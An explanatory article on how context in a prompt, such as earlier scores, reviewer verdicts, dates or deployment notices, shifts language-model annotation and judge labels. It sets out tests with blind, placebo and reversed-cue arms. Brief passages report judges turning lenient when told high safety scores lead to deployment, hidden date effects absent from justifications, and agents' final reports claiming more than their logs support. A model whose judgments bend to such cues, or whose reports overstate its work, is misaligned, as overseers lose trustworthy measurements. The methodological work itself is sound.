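# How context and stated beliefs in a prompt change a language model's classifications, and when the labels can still be used as measurements

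## Using a language model as a measuring instrument

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now do much of the sorting and grading that people used to do by hand. Annotation means labeling texts for research or moderation, as when a political scientist has a model mark which of 50,000 speeches mention immigration. A judge is a language model that grades or classifies the outputs of other AI systems. In both roles the model is a measuring instrument, because people use its labels as data to compute a percentage or decide whether a product is fit for release.

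A model's label for a text can change when only the rest of the prompt changes. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 score one piece of creative writing from 0 to 5. Their scoring guide reserved 5 for excellent work and called anything from 4 up to 5 very good. When the prompt held only the task, the text and the scoring guide, the average over 100 calls was 5.00. When the researchers added a line marking the text as a revision and another giving a score from an earlier round, the average fell to 4.36. They made up the earlier score, trying 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 and 3.9, and which one they used had almost no effect on the first digit of the result. They chose this text for close study because it showed a strong effect, so the result doesn't indicate how often such shifts occur.

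The piece of writing is the item, meaning the text, answer or record of an agent's actions that needs a label. The two added lines are context, which is everything in the prompt other than the item, the label definitions and the output format. A cue is a specific piece of context whose effect a researcher wants to test. Context contamination is a change in an item's label caused by context that should not affect the label.

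Gupta, Nair and colleagues (*Context Over Content*, 2026) found similar movement across a whole set of items. They had three models label the same 1,520 chatbot answers safe or unsafe, changing only a notice in the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. One notice stated that models with consistently high safety scores would be deployed to millions of users. DeepSeek-R1-32B labelled 33.1% of the borderline answers from one benchmark unsafe without a notice and 23.3% with this one. This was the largest shift on the two safety benchmarks. For each judge and notice, the average shift was between 2.2 and 3.5 percentage points towards leniency. On borderline answers from the second benchmark, however, the deployment notice raised DeepSeek's unsafe rate by 2.4 points.

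Context enters the prompt differently in annotation and in judging. In annotation, the researcher usually writes the whole prompt and chooses whether to include details such as a speaker's party or a date, perhaps for good reason. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) likens the model to a trained coder who follows a codebook. In judging, software often assembles the prompt from the results of earlier steps. As Kapetanovic and colleagues point out, a score from a previous round can remain as a tag on a revised answer, even if nobody decided that it should influence the new score.

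### How a model produces a label

A language model receives the instructions, label definitions, context and item as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model uses this sequence to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The surrounding software selects one token, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again until the reply is complete. The label is whatever appears in the reply where the output format calls for one, such as the word "unsafe" or the digit 4.

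The item therefore has no channel of its own. An author's name two lines above it enters the same computation as the item's own words, and so does an instruction to disregard the name. In short form:

label = f(item, definitions, context)

Here f is the model with its trained parameters and settings. The output format also affects the result, but it normally stays the same from one item to the next. Gupta and colleagues describe their experiment with a formula of this kind, in which only the system prompt varies.

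Switching to a different model, or to a newer version of the same one, changes f. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) concludes from 14,882 judge calls that a new judge can rank the items in a different order, in which case no general conversion can recover the old scores from the new ones.

Strictly speaking, f gives a probability for each possible label, and the reply shows only one label chosen from these. GPT-4.1 can return the probabilities with its answer, and Kapetanovic and colleagues recorded them for the piece of creative writing. Without the added lines, the first digit of the score was 5 with probability 0.926 and 4 with probability 0.074. With them, it was 4 with probability 1.000, to three decimal places.

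A setting called temperature controls how the software chooses each token. At temperature 0, it always takes the most probable token. At higher temperatures, it draws at random, so less probable labels also appear. A cue can therefore shift the probabilities without changing the label at temperature 0. If the probability of "unsafe" drops from 0.95 to 0.60, the label is still "unsafe", but the item is now much closer to the boundary and a second cue could change its label.

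### The invariance condition

Suppose that a moderation team wants to know whether a post contains a threat, and that the prompt happens to include the name of the user who reported it. Replacing one name with another should leave the probability of every label where it was:

P(label | item, definitions, context A) = P(label | item, definitions, context B)

The upright bar means "given". The equation has to hold for every item and for every pair of contexts that should make no difference. Kapetanovic and colleagues tested a weaker version, in which only the average score has to stay the same. The average can stay the same even when individual labels change. For example, if a cue changes ten labels from "safe" to "unsafe" and ten others from "unsafe" to "safe", the percentage of "unsafe" labels stays the same.

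Psychometrics, the study of psychological tests, has a condition of the same form. *Position* (2025), a paper on giving human tests to AI systems, quotes the definition of measurement invariance that Meredith published in 1993:

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

People with the same level of the trait a test measures should have the same distribution of scores whichever group they belong to, such as men or women. Likewise, a language model should give the same item the same distribution of labels whichever context it appears in. This condition is easier to test on a model than on people, because testers cannot observe a person's trait and must estimate which people have the same level of it. With a model, anyone can copy an item unchanged into two prompts and compare the labels without knowing which label is correct.

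In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) showed OpenAI's GPT-4o 100 pairs of answers to everyday questions and asked which answer in each pair was better. They added sentences dating one answer to 2025 and the other to 1950. GPT-4o chose the first answer in 72% of pairs when it was dated 2025 and in 42% when it was dated 1950. Its written justifications never mentioned the dates, so someone reading only the justifications would have missed the effect.

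The researchers hold that an explanation's date should not affect a judgment of its quality. One could object that an explanation from 1950 may well be out of date, and that a careful human grader would want to know its age. The equation cannot settle this disagreement, because it applies only after someone has decided which context is irrelevant. Some context is relevant. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026), the added context consists of short explanations of terms that are regional or newer than the model's training data, and a label that changes after such an explanation may have improved.

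A judge that labels every answer "safe" satisfies the invariance equation perfectly, but its labels are useless. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore sets two requirements. The verdict must stay the same when an edit preserves the construct, the property that the label should capture, and it must change when a minimal edit alters the construct.

### Reliability and validity

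Reliability is how closely repeated measurements of the same item agree, and validity is how well a measurement reflects the property it is meant to capture. Poor reliability limits validity. Lin (2027) states in *From Prompts to Constructs* that the correlation between a measure and any outside criterion cannot exceed the square root of the measure's reliability. A reliability of 0.40 therefore caps that correlation at about 0.63, even when the criterion is free of error.

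High reliability does not guarantee accurate labels. Suppose a judge model labels 200 chatbot answers, 60 of which are unsafe. Each prompt includes a statement that a senior reviewer found the answer acceptable, which leads the judge to label only 40 answers unsafe. Repeated runs at temperature 0 return the same 200 labels, so agreement between runs is 100%, but every run gives the share of unsafe answers as 20% when the true share is 30%.

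Actual studies report agreement nearly as high. In *Reproducibility is not construct validity* (2026), a study of submissions to consultations, a model annotated the same material five times. The intraclass correlation was between 0.994 and 0.996, where 1 is perfect agreement. The study relies on external measures, rather than on this agreement, for evidence that the labels measure what they should.

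A contaminated prompt can look more reliable than a clean one. In the creative-writing case of Kapetanovic and colleagues, the most probable first digit had probability 0.926 without the irrelevant lines and 1.000 with them. Someone who chose between the two prompts by the consistency of that digit alone would have kept the contaminated one.

Errors that mostly run one way are the harmful kind, because errors in both directions partly cancel in a total. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, give an example from a study of coding agents, AI systems that write and run software. A model at temperature 0 had to decide whether the log of an agent's actions supported the claims in the agent's final report. The researchers coded 99 of those claims by hand, with the model's verdicts hidden from the coder. The model found support for 67% of them, the hand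 coding for 36%. In 37 cases the model alone credited the agent, in 7 cases the human coder alone did. Their study does not trace the leniency to any cue. It does show that a fixed prompt and a fixed model can produce labels that lean heavily to one side, and that only a comparison with an outside standard brings this to light. (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also caution that temperature 0 does not make a model fully deterministic in practice, so even the repeatability is approximate.)

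### Training-data leakage and sensitivity to wording

Machine-learning researchers already use the word "contamination" for the leakage of test items into a model's training data. Lin gives the example of a standard personality questionnaire whose questions appear word for word in web text, so a model's answers may reflect memorised associations. Such leakage changes f itself before anyone writes a prompt, so changing the context can't undo it. Context contamination, by contrast, comes from a cue in the prompt, and a fresh call without the cue is free of it.

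Sensitivity to wording and format is harder to isolate. Lin describes an experiment by Oh and Demberg in which renaming the options in moral dilemmas from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the GPT models' preferences. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), switching to a second prompt template with the same purpose changed which of two answers the judge preferred in 5 of 20 cases, a large share of a small sample. The paper concludes that "the judge" is the model and prompt together. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) reports the same instability for labels in social science, especially when the task requires interpretation, and *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) warns of hidden sensitivity to the wording of the safety policy a judge applies.

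In these experiments the prompt conveys the same information in a different form, whereas a cue adds information, or at least an assertion. Adding a cue also makes the prompt longer and changes its layout, so simply comparing prompts with and without it mixes the effect of the cue's content with the effect of the new length and layout. Kapetanovic and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their own result. The block they added contained an attempt number as well as the earlier score, and they cannot say which part changed the ratings. They suggest using a matching block with an irrelevant number. This would be a form of placebo context, which is added text of similar length and position that asserts nothing about the item.

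### Why assessors work blind

Medical researchers have long dealt with the same problem in people. In a clinical trial, some patients receive a new treatment and others a comparison, and an assessor rates how each patient is doing. Assessors who know which patients received the new treatment may unintentionally rate them more favourably. Researchers guard against this by blinding assessors, which means keeping them from knowing which treatment each patient received.

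The evidence that blinding assessors matters is decent, though weaker than the prominence of the practice might suggest. *The impact of blinding on trial results* pooled 12 studies covering 1,579 trials with yes-or-no outcomes and found, with low certainty, that trials without blinded assessors may overstate a treatment's benefit. Trials that blind their assessors can also differ from other trials in many other ways. Comparing blinded and unblinded assessments within the same trial avoids that problem, and three studies of this kind gave moderate certainty that unblinded assessment leads to overstated benefits.

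Clinical trials vary in how often they blind the people who assess outcomes. In *Blinded Outcome Assessment Was Infrequently Used and Poorly Reported in Open Trials*, Kahan, Rehal and Cro (2015) reviewed trials published in four leading medical journals in 2010 and found that blinded assessment was uncommon when patients or staff knew which treatment each patient received. Reported use was higher in *Blinding outcome assessors in randomised controlled trials of psychological interventions*, where 44 of 52 trials reported blind assessors, including all 18 that relied on assessors' ratings, the kind of measure most open to bias. The reason to blind assessors beforehand is that, according to *Blinding in Clinical Trials*, no method of analysis can reliably correct for bias from a lack of blinding once it has entered the data.

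Human assessors who have learned which treatment a patient received cannot unlearn it, but a language model that retains nothing between calls can classify the same item twice, once without the cue (the blind condition) and once with it (the informed condition). Researchers can therefore compare blind and informed classifications for every item in a dataset, a comparison that few medical trials include.

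## Deciding which context the classification may depend on

Before anyone can test for context contamination, they have to decide which parts of the prompt the label may depend on. The material in a prompt falls into four kinds: definitions, context that determines the item's meaning, evidence from outside the item, and irrelevant context.

### Four kinds of material

Definitions tell the model what a label means. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels* (Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2026) gives the example of the message "you are awful at this". It might count as toxic in an online game because it insults another player, but it might not count as hate speech because it doesn't target a protected group. A note that a platform tolerates swearing between friends is also part of the definition, even if the prompt presents it as background.

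The choice between reasonable definitions can greatly affect the labels. *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts* (2026) tested three models with competing definitions of six concepts, including protest, terrorism and hate speech. Switching definitions changed between 2.9% and 61.0% of the labels, depending on the concept and the model. Merely rewording a definition changed between 1.4% and 22.2%.

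Other context determines what the item means. "Sure you did" can be friendly or sneering, and a reader needs the previous message to know which. This kind of context changes people's labels too, in both directions. *Graphically Speaking* (2025) describes two earlier experiments. In one, 5% of the labels for 250 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages changed when annotators could see the page title and the previous comment, mostly from non-toxic to toxic. In the other, showing annotators the earlier messages in the thread cut the share of 8,000 tweets labeled abusive from 18% to 10%.

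Evidence from outside the item, such as a reviewer's verdict or an author's record of past violations, makes one label more probable without changing what the label or the item means. Irrelevant context, such as the name of the user who reported a post, doesn't change either meaning or make any label more probable.

A fact's role depends on the label. Suppose a researcher is labelling political speeches and the prompt names each speaker's party. The party is irrelevant to the label "mentions immigration". For "opposes immigration", it is evidence from outside the speech, because members of some parties oppose immigration more often. For "departs from the party line", the model needs to know the party.

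### A procedure for sorting context

Forensic science has faced the same problem, because an analyst comparing fingerprints may also hear that the suspect has confessed. The National Commission on Forensic Science, a United States body, took the view that analysts should rely solely on task-relevant information and that professional standards should specify what this is. Analysts do not agree on it by themselves. Gardner, Kelley and colleagues (2019), in *What do forensic analysts consider relevant to their decision making?*, found no consensus and concluded that each discipline must settle the question before it can manage context properly. For a language model, the codebook is the natural place to settle it, before labelling starts:

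1. Write down the property that the label should capture and what its users will do with it.
2. Print a complete prompt as the model receives it, including any tags and notes that software has added, and list every piece.
3. Ask whether the piece changes what the label means. If it does, treat it as a definition and give it to the model in the same words for every item.
4. If not, ask whether a reader who knew the definitions perfectly would still need the piece to understand the item. If so, it fixes the item's meaning and should stay.
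5. If not, ask whether the piece would make an informed person expect one label before reading the item. If so, it is outside evidence, and the planned use of the labels decides whether it stays.
6. Treat whatever remains as irrelevant. Remove it, or test its effect if removal is impractical.

Some pieces of context need splitting. A reviewer might write that "snow" means cocaine in a certain group chat and that the post is therefore harmful. The explanation of the slang clarifies what the post means, while the verdict is outside evidence. Having two people sort the list separately also helps, because a disagreement often means that nobody has clearly defined the property in step 1.

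A model may not use the context it is given well. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) compared how people and models label replies with and without the parent, the comment being answered. Among people who saw the parent, a reply was 3.36 times as likely to be labeled toxic if the parent was too, compared with 2.48 times among people who didn't see it. For Anthropic's Haiku model, showing the parent lowered the figure from 1.46 to 1.24. Part of the fall came from a contrast effect, in which the model apparently treats a toxic reply as milder when the parent is also toxic. With the parent shown, Haiku flagged 69% of the toxic replies to toxic comments and 73% of the toxic replies to civil ones. Without it, the figures were 68% and 65%.

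### Evidence from outside the item

Outside evidence is the hard case because it can make a label both more accurate and less useful. A reviewer's note can cause a helpful flip, correcting a label that was wrong without it, so leaving such notes out can leave some labels wrong.

Suppose that four out of five posts flagged by a certain reviewer turn out to be harmful. Before anyone reads the next flagged post, the odds that it is harmful are 4:1, or 80%. These are the prior odds. Suppose also that the text of this post points the other way, because wording like this is twice as common in safe posts as in harmful ones. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, multiplies the two:

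4/1 × 1/2 = 2/1

Odds of 2:1 are a probability of 67%, so a judge that is told about the flag should answer that the post is harmful, with 67% confidence.

The mistake comes when a moderator takes the 67% for an independent reading of the text and combines it with the reviewer's flag:

4/1 × 2/1 = 8/1

The result is 89%, because the flag has been counted twice. The text should have lowered the probability from the flag-only 80% to 67%, but the moderator's figure rose instead. A blind judge would have reported only the evidence from the text, 1:2, and the moderator's multiplication would then have given the correct 67%.

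The judge in this example updates perfectly. A real model may give the flag too much or too little weight, but even sound updating makes the label depend on the flag, which is a problem when the label is meant to be independent. Sikorski and Gebharter discuss the same problem as the criminalist's paradox. A forensic scientist who uses the results of other forensic procedures may reach a more reliable conclusion, but that conclusion is less useful to a court that also hears those results, because it depends on them. Sikorski and Gebharter argue that this is a counterexample to the principle of total evidence, which holds that an inference should take account of all relevant information.

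Double counting is harder to spot when the judge gives only a label. In the example, the judge labels the post "harmful" with the flag and "safe" without it. If a company reports how often its judge agrees with its reviewers, this post counts as an agreement, although the text supported the opposite label.

Whether outside evidence may stay in the prompt depends on how the label will be used. If the label is the final decision on a post and nobody will combine it with the flag again, a label that takes the evidence into account is better. If the label is supposed to check the reviewer or serve as a second opinion, the judge must not see that evidence. Similarly, if the speaker's party helps determine who "opposes immigration" in the researcher's political speeches, a later comparison between parties will partly measure the model's associations with those parties.

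Someone who needs both independence and accuracy can collect the blind label first and then combine it with outside evidence, such as a reviewer's judgment. If a judge labels 70% of safe posts "safe" but also 35% of harmful ones, a "safe" label multiplies the odds that a post is safe by 0.70/0.35, or 2. These rates have to be measured on posts whose correct labels are known. Multiplying the odds this way also assumes that, among harmful posts and among safe ones, the judge's mistakes are unrelated to the reviewer's, which may not hold if the same posts mislead both.

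### When a definition has too little effect

A label can also depend too little on context that should determine it. *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2026) tested nine models on five datasets of tweets, game chat, news comments and forum posts. Each dataset had its own definition of toxic, hateful or offensive language. The models dated from 2023 to early 2025 and included GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3. Each model classified 1,000 texts sampled from each dataset. The first prompt only named the task. Later prompts included the dataset's own definition, four labelled examples, both together, or definitions borrowed from other datasets.

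With only the task name, the models labelled 80.3% of the texts correctly on average. With the dataset's own definition, they labelled 82.0% correctly. Across all the later prompts, including those with borrowed definitions, 34.8% of the initial errors disappeared. A rough calculation from the study's averages suggests that the dataset's own definition corrected a similar share. It changed 11.3% of the labels. With only two labels available, each change either corrected an error or created one, so a net gain of 1.7 points implies that it corrected about 6.5% of the labels and made about 4.8% wrong. Since 19.7% of the labels were wrong at the start, it corrected only about a third of the errors.

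The models also stated their confidence in each label from 0 to 100. Prompts corrected 51.8% of the errors made with a confidence between 60 and 70, but only 20.8% of those above 90. Repeated prompting didn't help much in a follow-up with six of the models, where the researchers supplied examples, then the definition, then a request to reconsider, all in one conversation. After three rounds, the models had corrected 18.7% of a sample of their errors. Larger models were not reliably easier to correct. Mistral-Small, with 24 billion parameters, corrected 44.2% of its errors, while Qwen-2.5, with 72 billion, corrected 27.8%.

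Yet the borrowed definitions did change the labels. Two narrow definitions of hate speech, which require an attack on someone's identity, produced too few positive labels, by 7.2 and 12.1 percentage points. The two broadest definitions produced too many, by 8.8 and 13.1 points. Average confidence was between 85.0% and 90.6% with the borrowed definitions and 88.1% with the right one, so users could not tell from it that the prompt contained the wrong definition. Casanova and colleagues point out that a model cannot determine which definition the user intended. Its stated confidence is at best confidence in the label given the instructions.

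Models can both resist correction and follow the wrong definition, because a definition can change enough labels to distort a total while leaving most of them the same. Even the most disruptive definition changed only 23.1% of the labels. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (2026) set a harder test by reassigning the definitions in three political codebooks so that they conflicted with the label names' original meanings. The models' labels rarely followed the reassigned definitions. The definition of hate speech may have had more influence because it is close to what a model already associates with "toxic".

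Some of the errors that resisted correction may come from the codebook or the reference labels rather than the models. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that a model can disagree with a reference label because it failed to apply a clear rule, because the codebook doesn't cover the distinction, or because the reference label is itself doubtful. Comparing the model's labels with human labels made from the same codebook won't necessarily reveal a gap in it. *What is a protest anyway?* (2025) simulates people and models working from a definition of protest that fails to exclude violent events. Both then label violent events as protests, so their labels can agree closely even though they measure the wrong thing.

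A quick check before labelling is to ask the model to explain the concept in its own words and compare the answer with the codebook. Casanova and colleagues scored how similar the two were for 54 combinations of model and dataset. After adjusting for differences between datasets, similarity correlated with accuracy at 0.41 when the prompt contained only the task name. When the prompt included the definition, the correlation fell to 0.25 and could have been due to chance. The check may help in choosing a model, but it can't replace comparing the model's labels with correct ones.

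### Information and wording

How much a definition helps depends on what the model has already learned. In *Much Ado about Prompting*, Çelebi and Penczynski (2026) used three codebooks written for people who annotate messages from economics experiments. One is for labeling whether a message contains a promise. The other two, for a voting game and a set of coordination games, are for labeling how many steps ahead a player reasons about the other players, a technical scale from game theory. The researchers varied how much of each codebook the prompt contained and, separately, the prompt's layout, framing and wording. The experiment took about 703,000 calls across four models.

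The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 show how much the information mattered. Accuracy here means agreement with human labels. The test includes only messages that two annotators independently labeled the same way, so it leaves out the most disputable ones.

| Task | One-line instructions | Full codebook text | Full text and worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promises (1,494 utterances) | 73.2% | 74.2% | 88.2% |
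| Reasoning steps, voting game (493 messages) | 47.4% | 81.3% | 84.0% |
| Reasoning steps, coordination games (851 messages) | 49.6% | 81.0% | 81.7% |

The codebook text added more than 30 points where the concept was unfamiliar and only one point for promises. The small gain from definitions of toxicity fits this pattern, since "toxic", like "promise", is a common word in training data. But the 21 worked examples for promises then added 14 points, so examples could change how the model classified promises even though the description barely had. Extra reasoning did not make up for a missing codebook. With only one-line instructions, it lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy on the voting game by 11.5 points.

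Surface form mattered much less. With the full codebook text in the prompt, a new layout significantly changed GPT-5.4's accuracy in only one of 12 comparisons. Changes to the framing helped in three of nine comparisons, by 2.8 to 3.6 points, but each of these added a sentence naming the kind of experiment, which arguably counts as information rather than framing. Accuracy was less stable for smaller models with short prompts. With one-line instructions, a new layout significantly changed the accuracy of Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 9B in half of the comparisons, raising it in some and lowering it in others.

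Çelebi and Penczynski also padded the codebook with irrelevant text and found no significant effect on GPT-5.4. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the model would ignore a reviewer's verdict, which is a claim about the item. Their statistical test detects only a net gain or loss in correct labels, so it can miss changes that cancel out. They also describe their material as a best case, with formal definitions and messages written in a narrow vocabulary. Codebooks for tweets or parliamentary speeches are often much less detailed.

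### The same changes given to people

People are also sensitive to instructions. Li, Papay and Klinger (2025), in *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, gave people and five open models the same prompts for two tasks, rating how offensive a text is and naming the emotion in it. Each task had a base prompt and nine variants, which made changes such as reordering or misspelling the labels, using a different set of labels, or adding definitions. Ten people answered each combination of prompt and text, and nobody saw more than one version of a task. Each model answered 100 times.

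The researchers measured how far each variant moved the distribution of answers away from that of the base prompt, on a scale where 0 means no difference. The average was 0.32 for people and 0.22 for models. The higher average doesn't show that people are more sensitive, because two samples of only ten answers will differ noticeably even when the instructions are identical. The spread is more informative. It was 0.03 for people and 0.14 for models, so the models' answers depended far more on the kind of change. In the offensiveness task, adding the word "or" to the list of labels moved Mistral-7B's answers by 0.05, while a scale with different gradations moved them by 0.57. For people, the same changes moved answers by 0.31 and 0.35.

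Li and colleagues conclude that typing errors and reversing the order of the labels affect people less than models. Their significance tests show that people were still affected, since reversing the order changed people's offensiveness ratings and typing errors changed the emotions people chose. Both people and models also responded to new sets of labels, which is legitimate because new labels change the question, whereas the order of the labels should not matter. The answers of people and models tended to be closer when both had received the same prompt, so a comparison with human labels is fairest when the model gets the same instructions as the human annotators.

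## Testing whether context changes the labels

Once a codebook specifies which context a label may depend on, a tester can check whether other context in the prompt also changes the label. The tester has the model classify the same items several times, changing only that other context, and counts the labels that change. Labels also change for other reasons, so most of the test's design serves to separate those changes from the ones the context causes.

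### Preparing the items

The tester keeps everything except the context the same across calls, including the wording of each item, the label definitions, the output format, the model version and its settings, and the program that reads the label from the reply. These are all fixed before the first call. Each classification should be a new call that contains no earlier answer. The tester should also mix the order of the calls for different versions of the prompt. If all the calls with the cue came last and the company updated its model halfway through, the update would look like an effect of the cue.

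The test items should include both clear and borderline cases. Labels on clear cases seldom change, so a test with only clear cases can miss a cue that matters, while a test with only borderline cases exaggerates the effect. The mix also affects the overall result. Suppose a test contains 200 posts of each kind, and a cue changes the labels of 2% of the clear posts and 20% of the borderline ones. The cue changes 11% of the labels in the whole test. If only a tenth of the posts on the platform are borderline, it would change 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20%, or 3.8%, of the labels there.

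Borderline items are also noisier. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) ran identical prompts repeatedly and found that token probabilities near 0 or 1 barely varied, while those between 0.2 and 0.8 varied significantly. Testers should pick the borderline items using, for example, a pilot run or disagreement between human annotators, not the test's own results. *The Coin Flip Judge?* sorts 29 questions into easy and hard by how often the judges' verdicts changed, then reports average flip rates of 2.9% for the easy questions and 23.6% for the hard ones. Sorting this way would produce some gap even if all the questions were equally hard, because chance alone makes some verdicts change more often than others.

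The tester also needs trusted labels for at least a random subset of the items, ideally from two people who apply the same codebook independently and never see the cue. Without trusted labels, the tester can tell that the model's labels changed but not whether they became more accurate.

### The five arms

The test uses five versions of the prompt, called arms after the treatment groups in a clinical trial. Every item goes through all five. The example below tests whether a reviewer's note in a moderation prompt changes the labels.

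| Arm | Text added to the prompt | Explanation that it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | None | None (the baseline for the other arms) |
| Blind repeated | None | The labels would have changed anyway |
| Placebo context | "A senior reviewer joined the team last spring and works weekday mornings." | Any extra text in this position would have had the same effect |
| Cue | "A senior reviewer examined this post yesterday and found it acceptable." | None (the arm under test) |
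| Cue reversed | "A senior reviewer examined this post yesterday and found it harmful." | Any verdict from a reviewer would have pushed the labels the same way |

Some published tests use fewer arms. Kapetanovic and colleagues used three to study earlier scores, and *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) compares blind and informed judgments of a fixed answer.

Leaving out a comparison condition can make an effect look much larger than it is. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, Hu and Qu (2026) gave six open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters questions from seven test sets. They then inserted some text, asked again, and counted how many correct answers became wrong. A request to double-check the answer made 10.3% of them wrong. Six neutral reminders, such as a line asking the model to review the question carefully, made 19.7% wrong. Six lines asserting a wrong answer, with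 no speaker named, made 66.5% wrong, and the same assertion from a panel of expert professors made 79.4% wrong. Comparing the expert panel only with the request to double-check would suggest an effect of 69 points, but naming the experts added just 12.9 points to the effect of the assertion alone. These models were answering questions rather than labelling items, and the second prompt contained their own first answer, so the percentages don't apply to annotation.

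The placebo should match the cue in length, position and format without asserting anything about the item, and such text can be hard to find. *The Copy Ceiling* (2026) tested whether background material helped a model write answers. The model did better with the right material than with none, but it also did better with other blocks of similar length from the same collection, and the test could not establish that the right content added anything. The other blocks were meant to be irrelevant, but some overlapped with the correct answers.

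*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) used a set of arms much like the five above. Five open judge models with 7 to 9 billion parameters chose between two summaries of a document. In most of the experiments, the same model had written both summaries, and they had the same content in different words. One arm labelled the first summary as written by a language model and the second as written by older software, and another arm swapped the labels. In the first arm, all the movement away from the blind verdicts was towards the summary that the labels favoured, but almost none of it was when the labels were swapped. If the judges had simply preferred one label, the swap should have reversed the direction of the movement.

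Badges meant to carry no information also changed the verdicts, and for three of the judges nearly all of the changes went in a single direction. This suggests that the presence of a label may have mattered more than its content. Comparing only the blind arm with the first labelled arm would have hidden this. But a badge that looks like a mark of quality arguably conveys information about the summary, so it is a weak placebo. The measure also gives only the direction of the changes, so a handful of changed verdicts could produce the same result as hundreds.

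Tapwal and colleagues added an arm in which they first showed the judges the swapped labels and then revealed the original ones. With an ordinary prompt, 76% to 85% of verdicts changed after the reveal. They didn't include an arm in which the judges were asked to decide again without a reveal, so some of these changes may come from the second request itself, as with Hu and Qu's request to double-check.

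### Counting the changes

Suppose that the only two labels are "harmful" and "not harmful". Let n be the number of items, b the number that change from "harmful" in the blind arm to "not harmful" in the cue arm, and c the number that change the other way. Then:

flip rate = (b + c) / n

net shift in "harmful" labels = (c − b) / n

noise floor = (items whose label differs between the two blind runs) / n

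Now suppose a judge labels 400 posts and calls 160 of them harmful in the first blind run. In the repeated blind run, 12 labels are different, so the noise floor is 12/400, or 3%. With the reviewer's note in the prompt, 44 labels differ from the first blind run. Of these, 36 change from "harmful" to "not harmful" and 8 change the other way:

flip rate = (36 + 8) / 400 = 11%

net shift = (8 − 36) / 400 = −7 percentage points

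The share of posts labelled harmful falls from 40% to 33%.

McNemar's test checks whether chance could explain the shift. It uses only the items whose labels changed. If the note had no effect, a change in one direction would be as likely as a change in the other, and the 44 changes would split about evenly. The test statistic measures how uneven the split is:

(b − c)² / (b + c) = 28² / 44 = 784 / 44 = 17.8

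If the note had no effect, the statistic would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time, and a split at least as uneven as 36 to 8 would come up about 3 times in 100,000. With fewer than about 25 changes, an exact version of the test is more accurate. It calculates the probability of a split at least that uneven by treating each change as a fair coin toss.

McNemar's test does not detect changes that cancel out. If 22 labels changed in each direction, the statistic would be 0 even though 11% of the labels had changed. This would matter little to a researcher who only needs the percentage of harmful posts, since that percentage would stay the same, but it would matter a great deal to people whose posts a moderator removes because of the labels.

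Reporting only a total or an average hides such changes. For most of the judges in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, adding irrelevant context barely changed the F1 score, a measure of accuracy that combines false alarms and missed cases. That score doesn't show how many individual labels changed. An overall score can also hide differences between identical runs. In *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025), researchers ran OpenAI's GPT-5 three times on 43 software requirements. The success rate stayed close to 96%, but the number of valid test cases differed between runs for 10 of the requirements.

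The tester can test the flip rate itself by recording, for each item, whether its label changed with the cue and whether it changed in the repeated blind run. Suppose that 4 of the 400 posts changed both times, 40 changed only with the cue and 8 changed only in the repeated run. McNemar's formula gives 32²/48, or 21.3. Counting changes in either direction, the cue therefore changed more labels than a rerun would have.

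### Each item as its own control

Both arms contain the same posts, so differences in subject, length or difficulty can't explain why a post's label changed. If the arms had used different batches of 400 posts, the 7-point gap might only mean that the cue arm's posts were milder.

Using the same items also makes the estimate more precise. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, explains the gain with a standard formula for the variance of a difference:

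Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

Here A and B are an item's results in two conditions, and the covariance, Cov(A, B), measures how much they vary together. Most posts get the same label with and without the note, so the covariance is large and the variance of the difference is small. In the example, the 95% confidence interval for the net shift, roughly the range of shifts compatible with the data, is −10.2 to −3.8 points. If the same percentages had come from two separate batches, the interval would be −13.7 to −0.3 points.

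### Comparing the cue with the placebo

Suppose that the placebo sentence changes 20 labels, 13 from "harmful" to "not harmful" and 7 the other way. The flip rate is 5% and the net shift is −6/400, or −1.5 points. Subtracting this from the shift with the cue leaves the part due to the note's content:

−7 − (−1.5) = −5.5 points

McNemar's statistic for the placebo is 6²/20, or 1.8, which is below 3.84. The cue therefore had a significant effect and the placebo didn't, but this doesn't show that their effects differ, because each test compares only one of them with the blind arm. If the cue's statistic had been 3.9 and the placebo's 3.8, only the cue's effect would have been significant, even though the two effects were nearly identical.

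The remedy is to compare the labels in the cue arm with those in the placebo arm, item by item. The cue arm has 132 harmful labels and the placebo arm has 154, a gap of 22. The strength of this evidence depends on whether the same items changed in both arms. If all 20 items that changed with the placebo also changed with the cue, the two arms disagree on only 24 items, split 23 to 1, and the statistic is 22²/24, or 20.2. If none of them did, the arms disagree on 64 items, split 43 to 21, and the statistic is 22²/64, or 7.6. The note's content has a detectable effect in both cases, but the tester needs to keep every label, not just the totals, to find out which figure is right.

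You can't subtract flip rates the way you can subtract net shifts. The cue's flip rate is 11% and the placebo's is 5%, but the two arms may disagree on from 6% to 16% of the items.

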